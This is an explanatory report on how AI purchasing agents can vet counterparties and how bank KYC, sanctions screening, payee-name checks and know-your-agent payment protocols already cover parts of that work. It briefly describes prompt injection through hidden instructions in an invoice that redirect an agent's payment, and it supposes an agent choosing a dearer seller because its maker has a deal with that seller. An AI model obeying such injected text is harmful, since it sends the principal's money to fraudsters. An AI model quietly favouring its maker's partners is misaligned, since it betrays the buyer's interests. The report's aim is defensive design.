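# When an AI agent should vet the parties it deals with and when it should rely on institutional checks

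## What does an agent need to know about a counterparty, and who else is already checking?

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions such as paying, ordering or signing on someone's behalf, with little or no approval of each step. Most current agents run on a large language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans its next steps on a task, acts with whatever tools it has, observes the outcome and repeats. An agent with a card number or a funded wallet can also make payments. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The counterparty is the other party to the payment or contract, and may be a person, a company or another agent.

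The words "agent" and "principal" come from the law of agency, which developed for human agents. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) sets out its basic rules. A human agent agrees to act for the principal's benefit and under the principal's control. The agent's authority covers what the principal has indicated, plus whatever the agent reasonably understands the job to need. An agent told to send a document by overnight mail can choose the courier, but one who spends $150 after being told to spend up to $100 may have to pay the other $50. Software cannot pay the $50, and no court can punish it, so principals need other ways to ensure that it takes the same care.

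Vetting means an agent's own steps to find out whether a counterparty is who it says it is and will do what it promises. A shopping agent, for example, might read a seller's reviews and look up its address. An institutional check comes from a bank, payment network, marketplace, registry or public authority, and others may rely on it. For instance, a marketplace may demand identity papers from a seller before listing its goods.

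### How much agents already buy

In retail, people use AI to browse far more often than to buy. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to US retail sites, measured in visits, was 91% above the previous year's level. Agents completed a small share of orders, but estimates of that share vary widely. Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives 0.4% of online transactions and 0.2% of their value. Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026) gives about one order in 6,150, or 0.016%, which is about 1/25 of Huxiu's share of transactions.

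Growth is fast from this low base. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the fraud-prevention company's own merchant network, reports that agent orders in late November were 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. The average agent order was $218, against $98 for direct purchases. Agents' share of sales should therefore be higher by value than by number of orders, so Huxiu's 0.2% probably comes from a different set of transactions. But PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026) reports that in September Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, thought consumers were not yet handing agents control of payment.

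Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* distinguishes such consumer-sized purchases, which suit ordinary card networks, from the tiny payments that software makes to other software for data or computing. Many of these tiny payments run on x402, a protocol that the crypto company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) cites a count by the analytics firm Chainalysis of more than 138 million x402 payments on one blockchain, Base, by the third quarter of 2026, over 87% of them for less than ten cents.

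Many of those payers are not agents. A scheduled script leaves the same trace on a blockchain as an agent. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, removed self-payments and other suspicious flows on three blockchains and estimated that agents accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining value. Hodge concedes that the estimate may be low, because the method treats an agent that repeatedly buys the same thing as a script.

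### Six things to know

A buyer may want to know at least six things about a counterparty, and different institutions cover them, where any institution does.

An agent first needs to know whether the counterparty is who it says it is. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the London security institute RUSI, gives an example. The British shoe brand Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026. The retailer Next acquired it, and the brand's website came down. Fraudsters then set up copycat sites, and by June ChatGPT was including some of them in its answers to shoppers.

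Identity is also what institutions check most. Registries record which companies exist, and banks identify the people who open accounts. In the UK, the payer's bank usually compares the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account. Certificate authorities vouch for websites, and browsers verify their certificates billions of times a day, according to *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a similar registry for AI agents. But a certificate only ties a connection to a web address, so a copycat shop can hold a valid one for its own address.

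An agent also needs to know whether a counterparty has the authority to act. An email may carry a genuine supplier's name, but the sender may not be authorized to change the bank details or grant a discount, and the same is true of a sales bot. Company registries list directors, but institutions rarely check further, and nobody routinely confirms that a given clerk or bot is authorized to make a particular agreement. Riedl and Desai point out that sellers have a similar problem, since a seller approached by an agent needs to know who the principal is before deciding whether to do business.

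The buying agent's own authority also matters, and researching the counterparty can't establish it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) contrasts conventional payments, where verifying the account, amount and recipient may be enough, with payments by agents, where the instruction, the agent's reading of it and the authority behind it also need verifying. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, separates evidence about the counterparty from evidence about the principal. The first shows whether the price, web address and payee are the expected ones, and the second shows whether this agent has permission for this action.

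An agent also needs to know whether a deal is legal, because even honest parties can break the law if the counterparty is on a sanctions list or the goods need a licence. Banks and card networks do most of this checking through sanctions screening, which compares names and accounts with official lists of parties the law forbids dealing with. Marketplaces also ban whole categories of goods. These controls suit payments of the size and frequency that people make. Hodge observes that x402 payments are too small to trigger almost any value threshold but numerous enough to trigger almost any count threshold, so monitoring built for people misses them by value and wrongly flags them by count.

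A firm's ability to perform is harder to look up. A registered, lawful and well-meaning firm can still run out of cash or stock, and in ordinary trade no authority certifies that it will not. Credit reference agencies sell estimates based on accounts and payment records, and marketplaces publish sellers' ratings, but both need a track record, which a new firm lacks. Buyers often reduce their risk by paying on delivery or through an escrow account, where a third party holds the money until the goods arrive.

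A firm that can deliver may still lie about what it is delivering, or hide a term that the buyer would have refused. Srivastava and Paul include one such fraud in their benchmark, in which the buyer pays the full price and the service secretly supplies a cheaper tier. They keep it as a control because none of the five levels of evidence they model can reveal it. Institutions mostly deal with such dishonesty afterwards, through courts, consumer-protection authorities and the card networks' procedures for reversing payments. Buyers can learn of it earlier from reviews if previous buyers noticed it.

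Outside regulated tariffs, hardly any institution checks whether a price is fair. Riedl and Desai cite a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. Checking the seller's identity would not have stopped that purchase. Srivastava and Paul give the example of a seller with the correct web address and a real service who charges 30% above its own listed price. Six of the twenty types of fraud in their benchmark involve a counterparty that is who it claims to be. Prices can also rise without fraud. In the clean traffic that Srivastava and Paul generated from production data, 14.6% of purchases cost at least 15% more than the quote, so a high bill is weak evidence of cheating. The agent can also be at fault. Riedl and Desai imagine one that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys the more expensive one because the agent's maker has a deal with that seller.

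### Who has a duty to check

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules legally require banks and payment companies to identify their customers and understand their business. The checks they carry out to do this are called customer due diligence (CDD), and are more thorough when the risk is higher. In the UK, similar duties apply to some other businesses, including accountants and estate agents. An AI agent that opens accounts for a bank is carrying out the bank's legal duty, and the bank answers to its regulator if the agent skips a step.

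Financial firms now also deal with agents acting for customers. *‘Know your agent’* (Gordon, 2026) reports a speech by Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, part of the Chinese payments group Ant. Bian said financial institutions have to ask three questions in addition to the usual KYC: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" Checks that answer these questions are called know your agent, or KYA.

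An ordinary buyer has almost no legal duty to vet a seller. No regulator fines a café for failing to look up the directors of its napkin supplier, even if the café's agent places the order. The main exception is sanctions law, which in the UK and the US binds everyone, not only banks. Otherwise, a buyer who vets a seller does so to avoid losing money. The seller's bank gives the buyer only indirect help, since it identified the seller to meet its own obligations and will not show the buyer the file.

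The setting also matters, and Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance that all the agents share. In some deployments, one organisation governs every agent. In others, several organisations deploy agents on a shared platform under agreed rules, and the platform's operator can set conditions of entry and remove sellers who cheat. On the open internet, agents deal with each other under no central authority, and the organisation that deployed an agent cannot apply many of the useful controls itself.

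### Three cases

The following cases are hypothetical. In each, the principal is an ordinary buyer with no KYC duty.

**Case A: a payment of under a cent to a new data service.** A developer's agent needs one piece of live data and finds a service that it has never used. The price is $0.007, the median payment that Srivastava and Paul measured. (Their sample is narrow: six agents made the payments, and one of the six made 81.6% of them. The mean on x402 is much higher. Visa's totals to April 2026, $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions, work out at about 14 cents each.)

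Payment follows the x402 steps that Hodge describes. The agent requests the data, and the server replies with a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation attached, and an intermediary called a facilitator verifies the signature and records the payment on a blockchain. No human approves the payment. The agent pays before it receives the data, and nobody can reverse the payment once it has settled. The agent can see a web address, a wallet address and a price.

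**Case B: a known supplier's invoice with changed bank details.** A very small business lets its agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A supplier it has used for two years sends a £900 invoice that matches an order but has new bank details. RUSI describes a similar business, in which a fraudster hides instructions in the invoice text to make the agent pay a different account, a technique called prompt injection. In case B, the agent does not know whether this is fraud or the supplier has changed banks. The owner also has not said whether the agent may pay an account it has never paid before. RUSI distinguishes between authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details and wider discretion to choose who receives the money.

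**Case C: a year-long supply contract with a newly formed company.** A small business wants packaging for the coming year and tells its agent to find a supplier and agree terms. The lowest quote comes from a company that registered four months ago and has filed no accounts. The company would charge £2,000 a month for twelve months, with the first month payable on signing. Its AI agent handles the negotiation.

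By the time the agent has to act, other parties have already covered some of the six points:

| | A: data service | B: changed bank details | C: new supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Certificate authority, for the web address only | The new account's bank, for its holder; the payer's bank can compare names | Company registry; the company's bank |
| Authority to act | Nobody | Nobody | Registry, for the directors; nobody, for the sales agent |
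| Legality of dealing | Possibly the facilitator | Both banks | Banks, at each payment |
| Ability to perform | Nobody | No institution, but the principal has two years of deliveries to go by | Credit agencies, with almost no history to use |
| Honesty about goods and terms | Nobody | No institution, but the principal knows the goods | Nobody before delivery |
| Fairness of price | Nobody | No institution, but the invoice matches the order | No institution, but the agent has rival quotes |

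## What do know-your-customer checks establish, and what do they leave unchecked?

Know-your-customer rules exist to keep criminals out of the financial system, and they help a buyer mainly by making it harder for a thief to hold an account. The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that adopted its current Recommendations in February 2012 and last amended them in June 2026 (FATF, 2012). Countries write the Recommendations into national law, and FATF assesses how well they do it. FATF can put countries with serious gaps on a public "grey list", and it added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq in June 2026 (FATF, 2026).

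### Opening an account, step by step

Suppose the four-month-old packaging company in case C wants a business account. The bank first identifies the company by collecting its name, legal form and address and the names of the people who run it. It then verifies these details against reliable documents or data that do not depend on the customer's word. For a company this usually means the company registry, so any weakness in the registry also weakens the bank's check. The UK registry, Companies House, used to record directors' names without checking them, and has required new directors to prove their identity only since November 2025.

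Next the bank looks for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. Many countries set the threshold at 25% of the shares. The 2016 US rule covers anyone with at least 25% of the equity, plus one person who runs the company. If five partners hold 20% each, a US bank need only record the person who runs the company. In a 2022 review of its own standards, FATF found that only 9% of the countries it had assessed were effective at keeping company ownership transparent.

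The bank also asks what the account is for. The packaging company might say it expects a dozen business customers who pay a few thousand pounds a month each. The bank then uses that answer as a baseline for monitoring, comparing the company's transactions with what it knows about the business. If £80,000 comes in from strangers within a week and is sent abroad the day it arrives, the bank's software should raise an alert.

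When a bank suspects that money comes from crime, it must report this to the national financial intelligence unit, the public body that collects such reports. The law forbids the bank from revealing the report, because a warning would help the suspect move the money. A buyer's agent may therefore see nothing unusual in a company's invoices, account number or payment page, even if the company's bank has reported it several times.

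A bank that cannot complete the identity, ownership or purpose checks must turn the customer away or end the relationship, and consider filing a suspicious transaction report. It may also have to repeat the checks on existing customers, for instance if it doubts the information they gave earlier. For one-off customers, the FATF threshold for these checks is generally 15,000 dollars or euros, with separate rules for wire transfers.

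### Lighter and heavier checks

Under what FATF calls the risk-based approach, a bank adjusts these steps to how likely it thinks a customer is to launder money. In simplified diligence, it might verify identity after opening the account, update the file less often, or infer the account's purpose from its type. In enhanced diligence, it might ask where the customer's wealth came from, require a senior manager's approval, and watch transactions more closely. Foreign politicians always get enhanced diligence, and a bank may not use simplified diligence where it suspects a crime. In February 2025, FATF changed its standard to require countries to allow and encourage simplified measures where risk is low.

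"Passed KYC" can mean anything from a quick document check to weeks of questions, and the payer usually cannot find out which a counterparty went through. The bank also rates its customer on the risk of money laundering, not late delivery, so a small domestic packaging firm that the bank considers low-risk may still be a high-risk supplier for a café.

Checks also vary in age. US banks used to have to identify a company's beneficial owners each time it opened a new account. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) lifted this requirement in an order dated 13 February 2026, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, a federal office for small businesses. Banks must now identify the owners when a company opens its first account, when they learn facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, and when their own risk procedures call for it. They must still monitor transactions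 and report suspicions. But if a company changes hands after opening its first account and the bank doesn't find out, the bank may still have the old owners' names on file when the company opens a second.

FinCEN proposed on 17 November to make this relief permanent, and comments are due by 19 January 2027. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), a law firm's briefing, supports this change because it considers asking the same customer for the same facts again to be of little value and a source of much friction. It calls two other parts of the proposal more politically controversial. One would confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and work authorisation where other risk factors warrant it. The other would stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number when they identify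 an owner.

An April proposal on the programmes banks run to meet all these duties would separate flaws in a programme's design from failures in its daily operation, so that supervisors stop treating one as the other (FinCEN, 2026). The US government has also dropped most of the separate requirement that companies report their owners to it (Sanneh, 2026, *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*). That makes the bank's own file more important.

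A single EU regulation will replace much of the current mix of national rules from 10 July 2027. The EU chose a regulation, which binds firms directly, because member states had applied the earlier directive inconsistently. A new agency, the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), is writing the details. AMLA's *Consultation Paper on Draft RTS under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026) covers the information that firms must collect under standard, simplified and enhanced due diligence.

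Banks should redo the files of high-risk customers first and can finish the others after July, according to *AMLR is approaching*, a briefing from another law firm, Loyens & Loeff. From 2028, AMLA will directly supervise financial firms that operate in at least six member states and have a high risk profile, as Regulation Tomorrow's *AMLA publishes its final report on draft ITS on cooperation* (2026) explains.

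### When one firm may rely on another's check

FATF's Recommendation 17 sets out when one financial firm may accept another's diligence instead of repeating it, and is the best-developed legal model of this kind of reliance. Suppose a wealth manager introduces a client to a bank. If national law allows it, the bank may rely on the wealth manager's checks of the client's identity, the beneficial owners and the purpose of the relationship. It may not rely on the wealth manager for monitoring, which makes sense because the wealth manager will not see what later passes through the account.

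Reliance comes with conditions. The bank must:

- get the identity, ownership and purpose information immediately, and not just an assurance that someone has checked;
- satisfy itself that the wealth manager will hand over copies of the underlying documents on request and without delay;
- satisfy itself that a regulator supervises the wealth manager, and that the wealth manager has measures in place to do proper diligence and keep records;
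- take into account the risk of the country where the wealth manager is based.

Even then, the bank remains ultimately responsible for the customer checks. If the wealth manager accepted a forged passport, the bank cannot defend itself to its regulator by blaming the wealth manager.

The coming EU rules have the same structure. *Article 48 General provisions relating to reliance on other obliged entities* (2024) lets a firm rely on others in or outside the EU if they apply the regulation's diligence and record-keeping rules, or equivalent ones, under supervision. *Article 49 Process of reliance on another obliged entity* (2024) requires the relying firm to obtain the necessary information and make sure it can get identity documents and other supporting evidence on request.

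FATF distinguishes outsourcing from reliance. A contractor that checks passports for a bank follows the bank's procedures under the bank's control, so the checks legally count as the bank's own. Reliance applies when the other firm has its own relationship with the customer and follows its own procedures.

An agent in case C that infers a company has been checked because it has a bank account should give that inference much less weight than a bank gives to a proper introduction. The agent can probably confirm that the bank is real and supervised, but it gets no information from the bank's file and has no right to ask for the documents. It also doesn't know whether the bank used simplified or enhanced diligence, or how long ago. A bank that relied on another bank this loosely would be breaking the rules, though an ordinary buyer would not. An extract from the company registry is better in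 one respect, because the agent can read the record itself.

### Sanctions lists and account names

Banks also screen payments against sanctions lists from bodies such as the United Nations, the US Treasury, the UK government and the EU. One Arabic or Russian name can have many spellings in the Latin alphabet, so the software scores how similar two names are instead of requiring an exact match, and holds the payment if the score passes a threshold. An analyst then compares other details, such as a date of birth or an address. A lower threshold catches more disguised names but also stops more payments involving people who merely share a name with someone on the list.

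Sanctions can apply to companies that appear on no list, so checking names is not enough. Under US Treasury guidance, if sanctioned people together own 50% or more of a company, the restrictions on them cover the company as well. UK law covers companies that sanctioned people control, as well as those they majority-own. A newly formed packaging company could therefore be off limits even if its name is on no list, and only someone who knew its owners could tell. An agent can easily search a public sanctions list for the seller's name, but the seller's bank is better placed to check ownership, if it identified the owners correctly.

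The other check compares the payee's name with the name on the account, and in the UK it is called Confirmation of Payee. The payer's bank asks the receiving bank whether the name fits, and the answer may be a match, a close match, no match, or that the check is unavailable. The payer can usually go ahead whatever the answer. Banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar service since October 2025. In a February paper on online fraud, FATF (2026) recommends such checks to make stolen money easier to trace.

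For the £900 invoice in case B, this is probably the most useful institutional check. The agent should enter the name it already has for the supplier, not the name on the new invoice. If the new account belongs to an unrelated person, the check should return "no match". That is a strong warning but not proof of fraud, because some honest firms trade under names that differ from those on their accounts.

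A match is less informative because it shows that the account is in that name, but not that the supplier sent the invoice. A fraudster can register a company with a similar name and open an account for it, and the bank would then correctly confirm that company's name.

In case A there is no account name to check, only a wallet address, a string of characters that its holder may have created without going through any financial firm. New US rules on money laundering and sanctions for companies that issue stablecoins, the dollar-linked tokens common in such payments, are due to take effect by 18 January 2027, according to the accounting firm BDO. An issuer can identify the customers who buy tokens from it or redeem them. But not everyone who receives the tokens afterwards is its customer, and the data service may not be.

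### What a pass leaves open

A bank can do all of this well and still have a customer that nobody should pay in advance. It asks who owns the company and where the money comes from. If the packaging company takes the first £2,000 and then goes bust, the bank may have made no mistake, because its checks are meant to detect money laundering, not to predict business failure.

Taking payment with no intention of delivering is a crime, but a bank's checks when it opens an account seldom detect that intention. A first-time fraudster can present a real passport and a plausible business plan. The bank sees later evidence, such as complaints and odd payment patterns, before most buyers do, and may then freeze or close the account. Until it does, an outsider can see only that the account works.

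Card payments are a partial exception. The bank that processes a shop's card payments may have to cover refunds if the shop fails before delivering, so it has a reason to check whether the shop can deliver. It may also hold back part of the shop's takings as security. But it does this to protect itself and doesn't give buyers an assessment of the shop.

### Forged identities and borrowed accounts

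Everything so far assumes that the bank has identified the right person. Many banks now do this remotely. The customer photographs an identity document and records a short video, and software compares the two faces. Cheap image and video generation has made this check easier to fool. FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* describes criminals in one country who combined stolen identity documents with their own details to make "hybrid" identities, which they used to get past facial recognition and open bank accounts.

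Some of the attacks in the paper do not depend on defeating the original identity check. Malware can steal a genuine customer's login details and copy their browser's behaviour, which lets a criminal take over the customer's account. In another case, criminals used deepfakes of senior executives in a video conference to persuade a firm's chief financial officer to send $25 million to a fraudulent account. A correct identity check on the receiving account would not have exposed the deepfakes, because the deception targeted the payer.

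FATF suggests stronger "liveness" tests, which try to establish that a real person is in front of the camera, but warns that detection methods can quickly become obsolete. Other signs come from behaviour, such as several customers using the same device, an internet address that doesn't fit the customer's profile, or money that leaves as soon as it arrives. Banks can see these signs and a buyer's agent mostly can't, which is a good reason to leave this work to banks. The paper describes cases in which forged identities got through but doesn't give failure rates.

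Criminals can also avoid forgery by using someone else's account. A money mule is a person who lets criminals move money through their account, either for a fee or because they have been tricked. The bank's identity check on a mule is accurate because the name, face and address all belong to the account holder. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that 25 firms dropped 194,084 customers as suspected mules between January 2022 and September 2023, or about 9,200 a month. The firms reported only 37% of them to the National Fraud Database, which lets firms warn each other. Banks do find mules, but the total shows that a great many had already passed the entry checks.

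Some firms that form companies for clients have not asked for identification. *Global Shell Games* (2014) describes an experiment in which Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up anonymous companies, and emailed more than 3,700 such firms in over 180 countries. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for none. Many countries have tightened their rules since then, and the experiment tested company formation, not bank accounts. But banks rely on company records, so flaws in those records can weaken the banks' own checks.

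### What the system costs and what it stops

The US Government Accountability Office studied eleven banks in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) and estimated that their spending on complying with the main US anti-money-laundering law in 2018 ranged from about $14,000 to about $21 million. Costs tended to be proportionally higher for small banks. On average, verifying customers' identities accounted for 29% of the cost, and reporting suspicious and other activity accounted for 28%.

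The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system, and probably around 0.2%. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, estimates that anti-money-laundering policy has an effect of less than 0.1% on criminal finances and argues that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the money recovered.

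Defenders of the system argue, with good reason, that seizures are the wrong measure. The rules also aim to deter criminals by forcing them to carry cash, recruit mules or pay professional launderers, and none of that shows up as recovered money. The rules help police investigate other crimes too. In the same US study, more than 72% of surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used bank-filed reports in their investigations between 2015 and 2018. Also, nobody has a reliable figure for the total amount of criminal money, so any percentage of it is rough.

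The last reply also weakens the defence. Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018), in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?*, find that official evaluations lack the data to show whether the rules reduce crime. Investigators' widespread use of the reports shows that they find them valuable, but not that the system's benefits exceed its costs. The present evidence doesn't justify claiming that the system achieves nothing, or claiming with confidence that it is worth what it costs.

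A buyer's agent doesn't need to settle that argument, because it benefits from the checks however little money the authorities seize. If a bank has identified an account holder correctly, the police have someone to look for after a fraud, which deters some fraudsters. But given the figures, a working bank account isn't good evidence of honesty. Fraud is common despite the checks. According to FATF's February paper, it makes up more than 40% of all crime in the UK, and online scam cases in Singapore rose 61% in two years. Those numbers partly reflect how much of life has moved online, so they don't measure how well banks check their customers.

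### Honest customers turned away

Stricter checks also cause institutions to treat honest parties as suspects more often. A bank may face a large fine for accepting a criminal but loses only a small profit by wrongly rejecting a small customer, so dropping a whole category of customers is often cheaper than examining each one. This practice is known as de-risking.

Charities that work in conflict zones are a well-known example. In a 2017 study by the Charity & Security Network, an American association of nonprofits, two-thirds of US nonprofits that worked abroad reported banking problems, such as delayed transfers and closed accounts. Small firms are also affected. Major UK banks closed more than 140,000 business accounts in a year, about 2.7% of the total, according to figures Parliament's Treasury Committee published in February 2024. The banks had many reasons, including dormant accounts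 and customers who didn't answer requests for information, so only some of these closures were false alarms.

FATF has accepted that its own standards contributed to the problem. In 2025 it changed them to favour simplified measures, partly to help people who struggle to get accounts. In June 2026 it also amended its sanctions standard so that sanctions do not block the money and goods needed for humanitarian aid. It is uncertain whether banks will respond, since being allowed to do less doesn't stop them from fearing a fine.

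An agent should be careful about what it infers from a bank's refusal. If the packaging company in case C asks for payment through an unfamiliar provider because a high-street bank turned it down, the refusal could be a warning sign. It could also mean that the company is new, that its owner recently arrived in the country, or that the account was too small to justify the bank's paperwork.

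## How are institutions extending their checks to AI agents?

A bank that knows its customer still can't tell whether the customer's AI agent has understood its instructions or whether a malicious web page has hijacked it. Know-your-agent (KYA) checks deal with part of this problem by covering the agent, its operator and its mandate, which is a signed, machine-readable record of what the principal has authorised the agent to do.

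A card network registers the agent and its operator before the agent buys anything. When the agent visits a shop's website, the shop or the company that carries its web traffic checks the agent's signature. At checkout, the payment firms and the shop check the mandate. If the customer later disputes the purchase, the same records serve as evidence.

### One purchase, step by step

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay mainly help a shop recognise an agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) handles the mandate and leaves recognising agents to other protocols, so one purchase could use both kinds of scheme. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample order in which a user wants limited-edition gold sneakers from one named shop for no more than $200.

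The agent's developer registers with Visa or Mastercard well before the agent places an order. The developer keeps a private key, which the agent uses to sign its messages, and the network lists the matching public key in a directory so that others can check the signatures. Mastercard verifies each agent before letting it transact. The agent can then pay with "agentic tokens", secure codes that fit the card fields on an ordinary checkout page (Fourez, 2025, *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*).

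Next the user approves two mandates. The checkout mandate limits what the agent may buy and from whom, and the payment mandate limits how much it may pay and to whom. AP2 calls them "open" at this stage because they don't yet refer to a particular sale. The user reads and signs them on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code without a language model. In the sample order they expire after an hour, and they name the agent's key so that no other agent can use them.

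AP2 allows two ways of vouching for the user's approval. An outside issuer can give the user a signing credential that works with many agents. Alternatively, the company that provides the agent can sign after the user consents. This is simpler to set up, but every shop must then decide whether to trust that company.

*Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, describes the checks that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, runs for the shop under both card schemes when the agent visits. Cloudflare finds the agent's key in the network's directory and confirms that the request has not expired. It rejects any request whose one-time code it has seen recently, since a repeated code suggests somebody has copied an earlier message. It also reads a tag to see whether the agent is browsing or paying, and then verifies the signature.

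Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) ties each signature from an agent to one website and one page, so a thief can't reuse it elsewhere. A valid signature shows that the request came from whoever holds the registered key, but not that the agent has understood the user or is choosing sensibly.

When the agent has filled its basket, the shop signs a document listing the sneakers and their $199 price. The agent then signs "closed" versions of both mandates. Each contains a hash of the shop's document, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the document.

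The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, the wallet or card company that holds the user's payment details. The provider confirms that $199 is within the limit and that the shop is on the user's list, then releases a payment token. The agent passes the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, which checks the basket against the mandate. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The shop and the processor both issue signed receipts.

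A shop that can't tell whether the order fits the mandate can return an error and bring the user back to approve the purchase directly. In a dispute, the parties can use the mandates and receipts to see what the user approved and what the shop sold. AP2 supplies this evidence but leaves the dispute procedure to others.

### What a mandate can and cannot limit

Mastercard and Google have also developed Verifiable Intent, a format for such mandates that works with AP2. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) presents it as a shared record that customers, shops and card issuers can rely on. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification, links three signed credentials. The card provider gives the user one that lasts about a year, and the user gives the agent one that lasts 1 to 30 days. The agent signs the last one, which expires after about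 five minutes, so a thief who stole only that credential would have little time to use it.

Software can enforce the limits on amount, payee and merchant. Brand, colour and size are included only for information. The system should therefore stop an agent from paying $250 for the sneakers, but it might not stop the agent from buying the wrong size.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker and require ordinary code to do all the verification. They accept that an attacker might still steer the agent towards a bad product, and rely on the mandate to cap the loss.

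Capping an agent's payments is sensible because software can be fooled, but a cap does not help the agent choose a better seller. In case C, the small business could allow one payment of up to £2,000 a month, at most twelve times. It could then lose no more than £24,000 whatever the agent did, but the packaging company could still take the first payment and disappear.

Circumstances can also change after the user signs. An individual's draft at the IETF, which develops many internet standards, points out that Verifiable Intent limits merchants, items, payees and amounts but does not make the payment depend on outside conditions at the time it happens. For example, if an approved shop went into administration in the third week of a 30-day mandate, the mandate would still be valid.

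### Paying first with x402

The data service in case A needs almost none of these checks. According to Polygon's developer documentation, an x402 exchange requires no sign-up or contract, and the server settles the payment before it returns the data.

The existing check covers only the payment. The server can verify the payment itself or use a facilitator, which, as Coinbase explains, acts on the seller's behalf. The seller can therefore be sure of its money before it hands over any data, but the buyer has no assurance that the data will arrive or be accurate.

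The protocol also doesn't require anyone to identify the agent, its operator or the seller, or to produce a mandate. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC and runs two facilitators, stresses that x402 is a way of negotiating payment, not a payment system. Other layers can therefore add checks. AP2's documentation includes a sample purchase that combines mandates with x402, and a principal can use a wallet that refuses payments above a set amount. These additions protect the principal against overspending, which is useful when an agent makes thousands of tiny payments, but they don't check the seller's quality.

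Some sellers let the buyer authorise a maximum and pay only for what it uses, or settle many payments together later, according to Coinbase's documentation. A buyer with a complaint may still struggle to prove what happened. *Cedulon* (2026), another individual's draft that the IETF has not endorsed, argues that agent payments lack a common record of whether policy allowed the purchase, which offer the agent accepted and what the seller delivered. It proposes signed receipts, but proof of delivery is strongest when the seller countersigns, and a dishonest seller has little reason to do so.

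### Keeping the reasoning away from the money

In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, published by the International Monetary Fund in April 2026, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) suggest a general division of work in which agents reason about what the user wants and fixed rules control whether money moves. They offer this as a framework for discussion, without recommending particular policies, and their views are not necessarily the IMF's.

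Their argument starts from a difference between language models and payment systems. A model chooses its words partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A payment system has to treat the same instruction the same way each time, or auditors can't trace its decisions and courts can't easily enforce them. Making a model more predictable doesn't fully solve this, because a predictable model still isn't following a rule that a lawyer can read. Davidovic and Tourpe therefore separate three layers:

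- In the intent layer, the agent interprets a request such as "buy the latest book on this subject at the best price", searches, compares sellers and produces a structured instruction.
- In the authorisation layer, fixed rules compare that instruction with the mandate, spending limits and sanctions lists. If it fails, the system rejects it or sends it back to the agent for revision.
- In the settlement layer, the payment system carries out the approved instruction exactly as it stands.

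Suppose the owner in Case B lets the agent pay existing suppliers only at bank details the owner has already approved. The agent might accept everything in the £900 invoice, including hidden instructions in its text, and the authorisation layer would still block payment to the new account. This protection doesn't depend on detecting fraud. It would also block the payment if the supplier really had changed banks, and the owner would then have to make a phone call to check the new details.

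Fixed rules help much less in case C, because no simple rule can determine whether a four-month-old company will deliver packaging for a year. The business could refuse every supplier under two years old, but it would then lose many honest suppliers and their low prices. Under the proposal, the agent chooses the seller in the intent layer, and the authorisation layer catches only the mistakes that somebody has written a rule against.

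The layers are also less clearly separated in practice. Visa and Mastercard already use statistical models to score payments for fraud just before authorisation. Davidovic and Tourpe allow such models to inform the rules as long as the final decision follows a rule. That keeps the decision traceable, but a rule that blocks every payment above a certain fraud score will repeat the model's mistakes.

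Open mandates also fit poorly with most payment law, which is written on the assumption that each payment order traces back to an instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised agent. Under an open mandate, the user approves a range of possible payments and may never see the one the agent makes. Davidovic and Tourpe conclude that the law needs a broader idea of authorisation, based on mandates that others can verify and audit.

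### The November 2026 pilots

Daly (2026), in *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*, describes two pilots that use parts of this design. In a live pilot, Visa worked with two payment-software companies, BILL and Billtrust, to let agents pay invoices that the buyer had already approved. Billtrust uses Visa's protocol to recognise and authenticate the agent, and BILL then completes the payment.

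The other pilot involved Kinexys, the blockchain unit of J.P. Morgan Payments, and the South Korean card company Hyundai Card. A Hyundai Card agent managed the euro balance in the company's Kinexys account in Frankfurt and could request currency trades to keep it topped up. A Kinexys agent verified the other agent's identity and authority, checked each request against a mandate that Hyundai Card had signed, and then carried out the trade, passed the request to a human or refused it. This is close to the IMF note's authorisation layer, with escalation as a third outcome besides approval and refusal.

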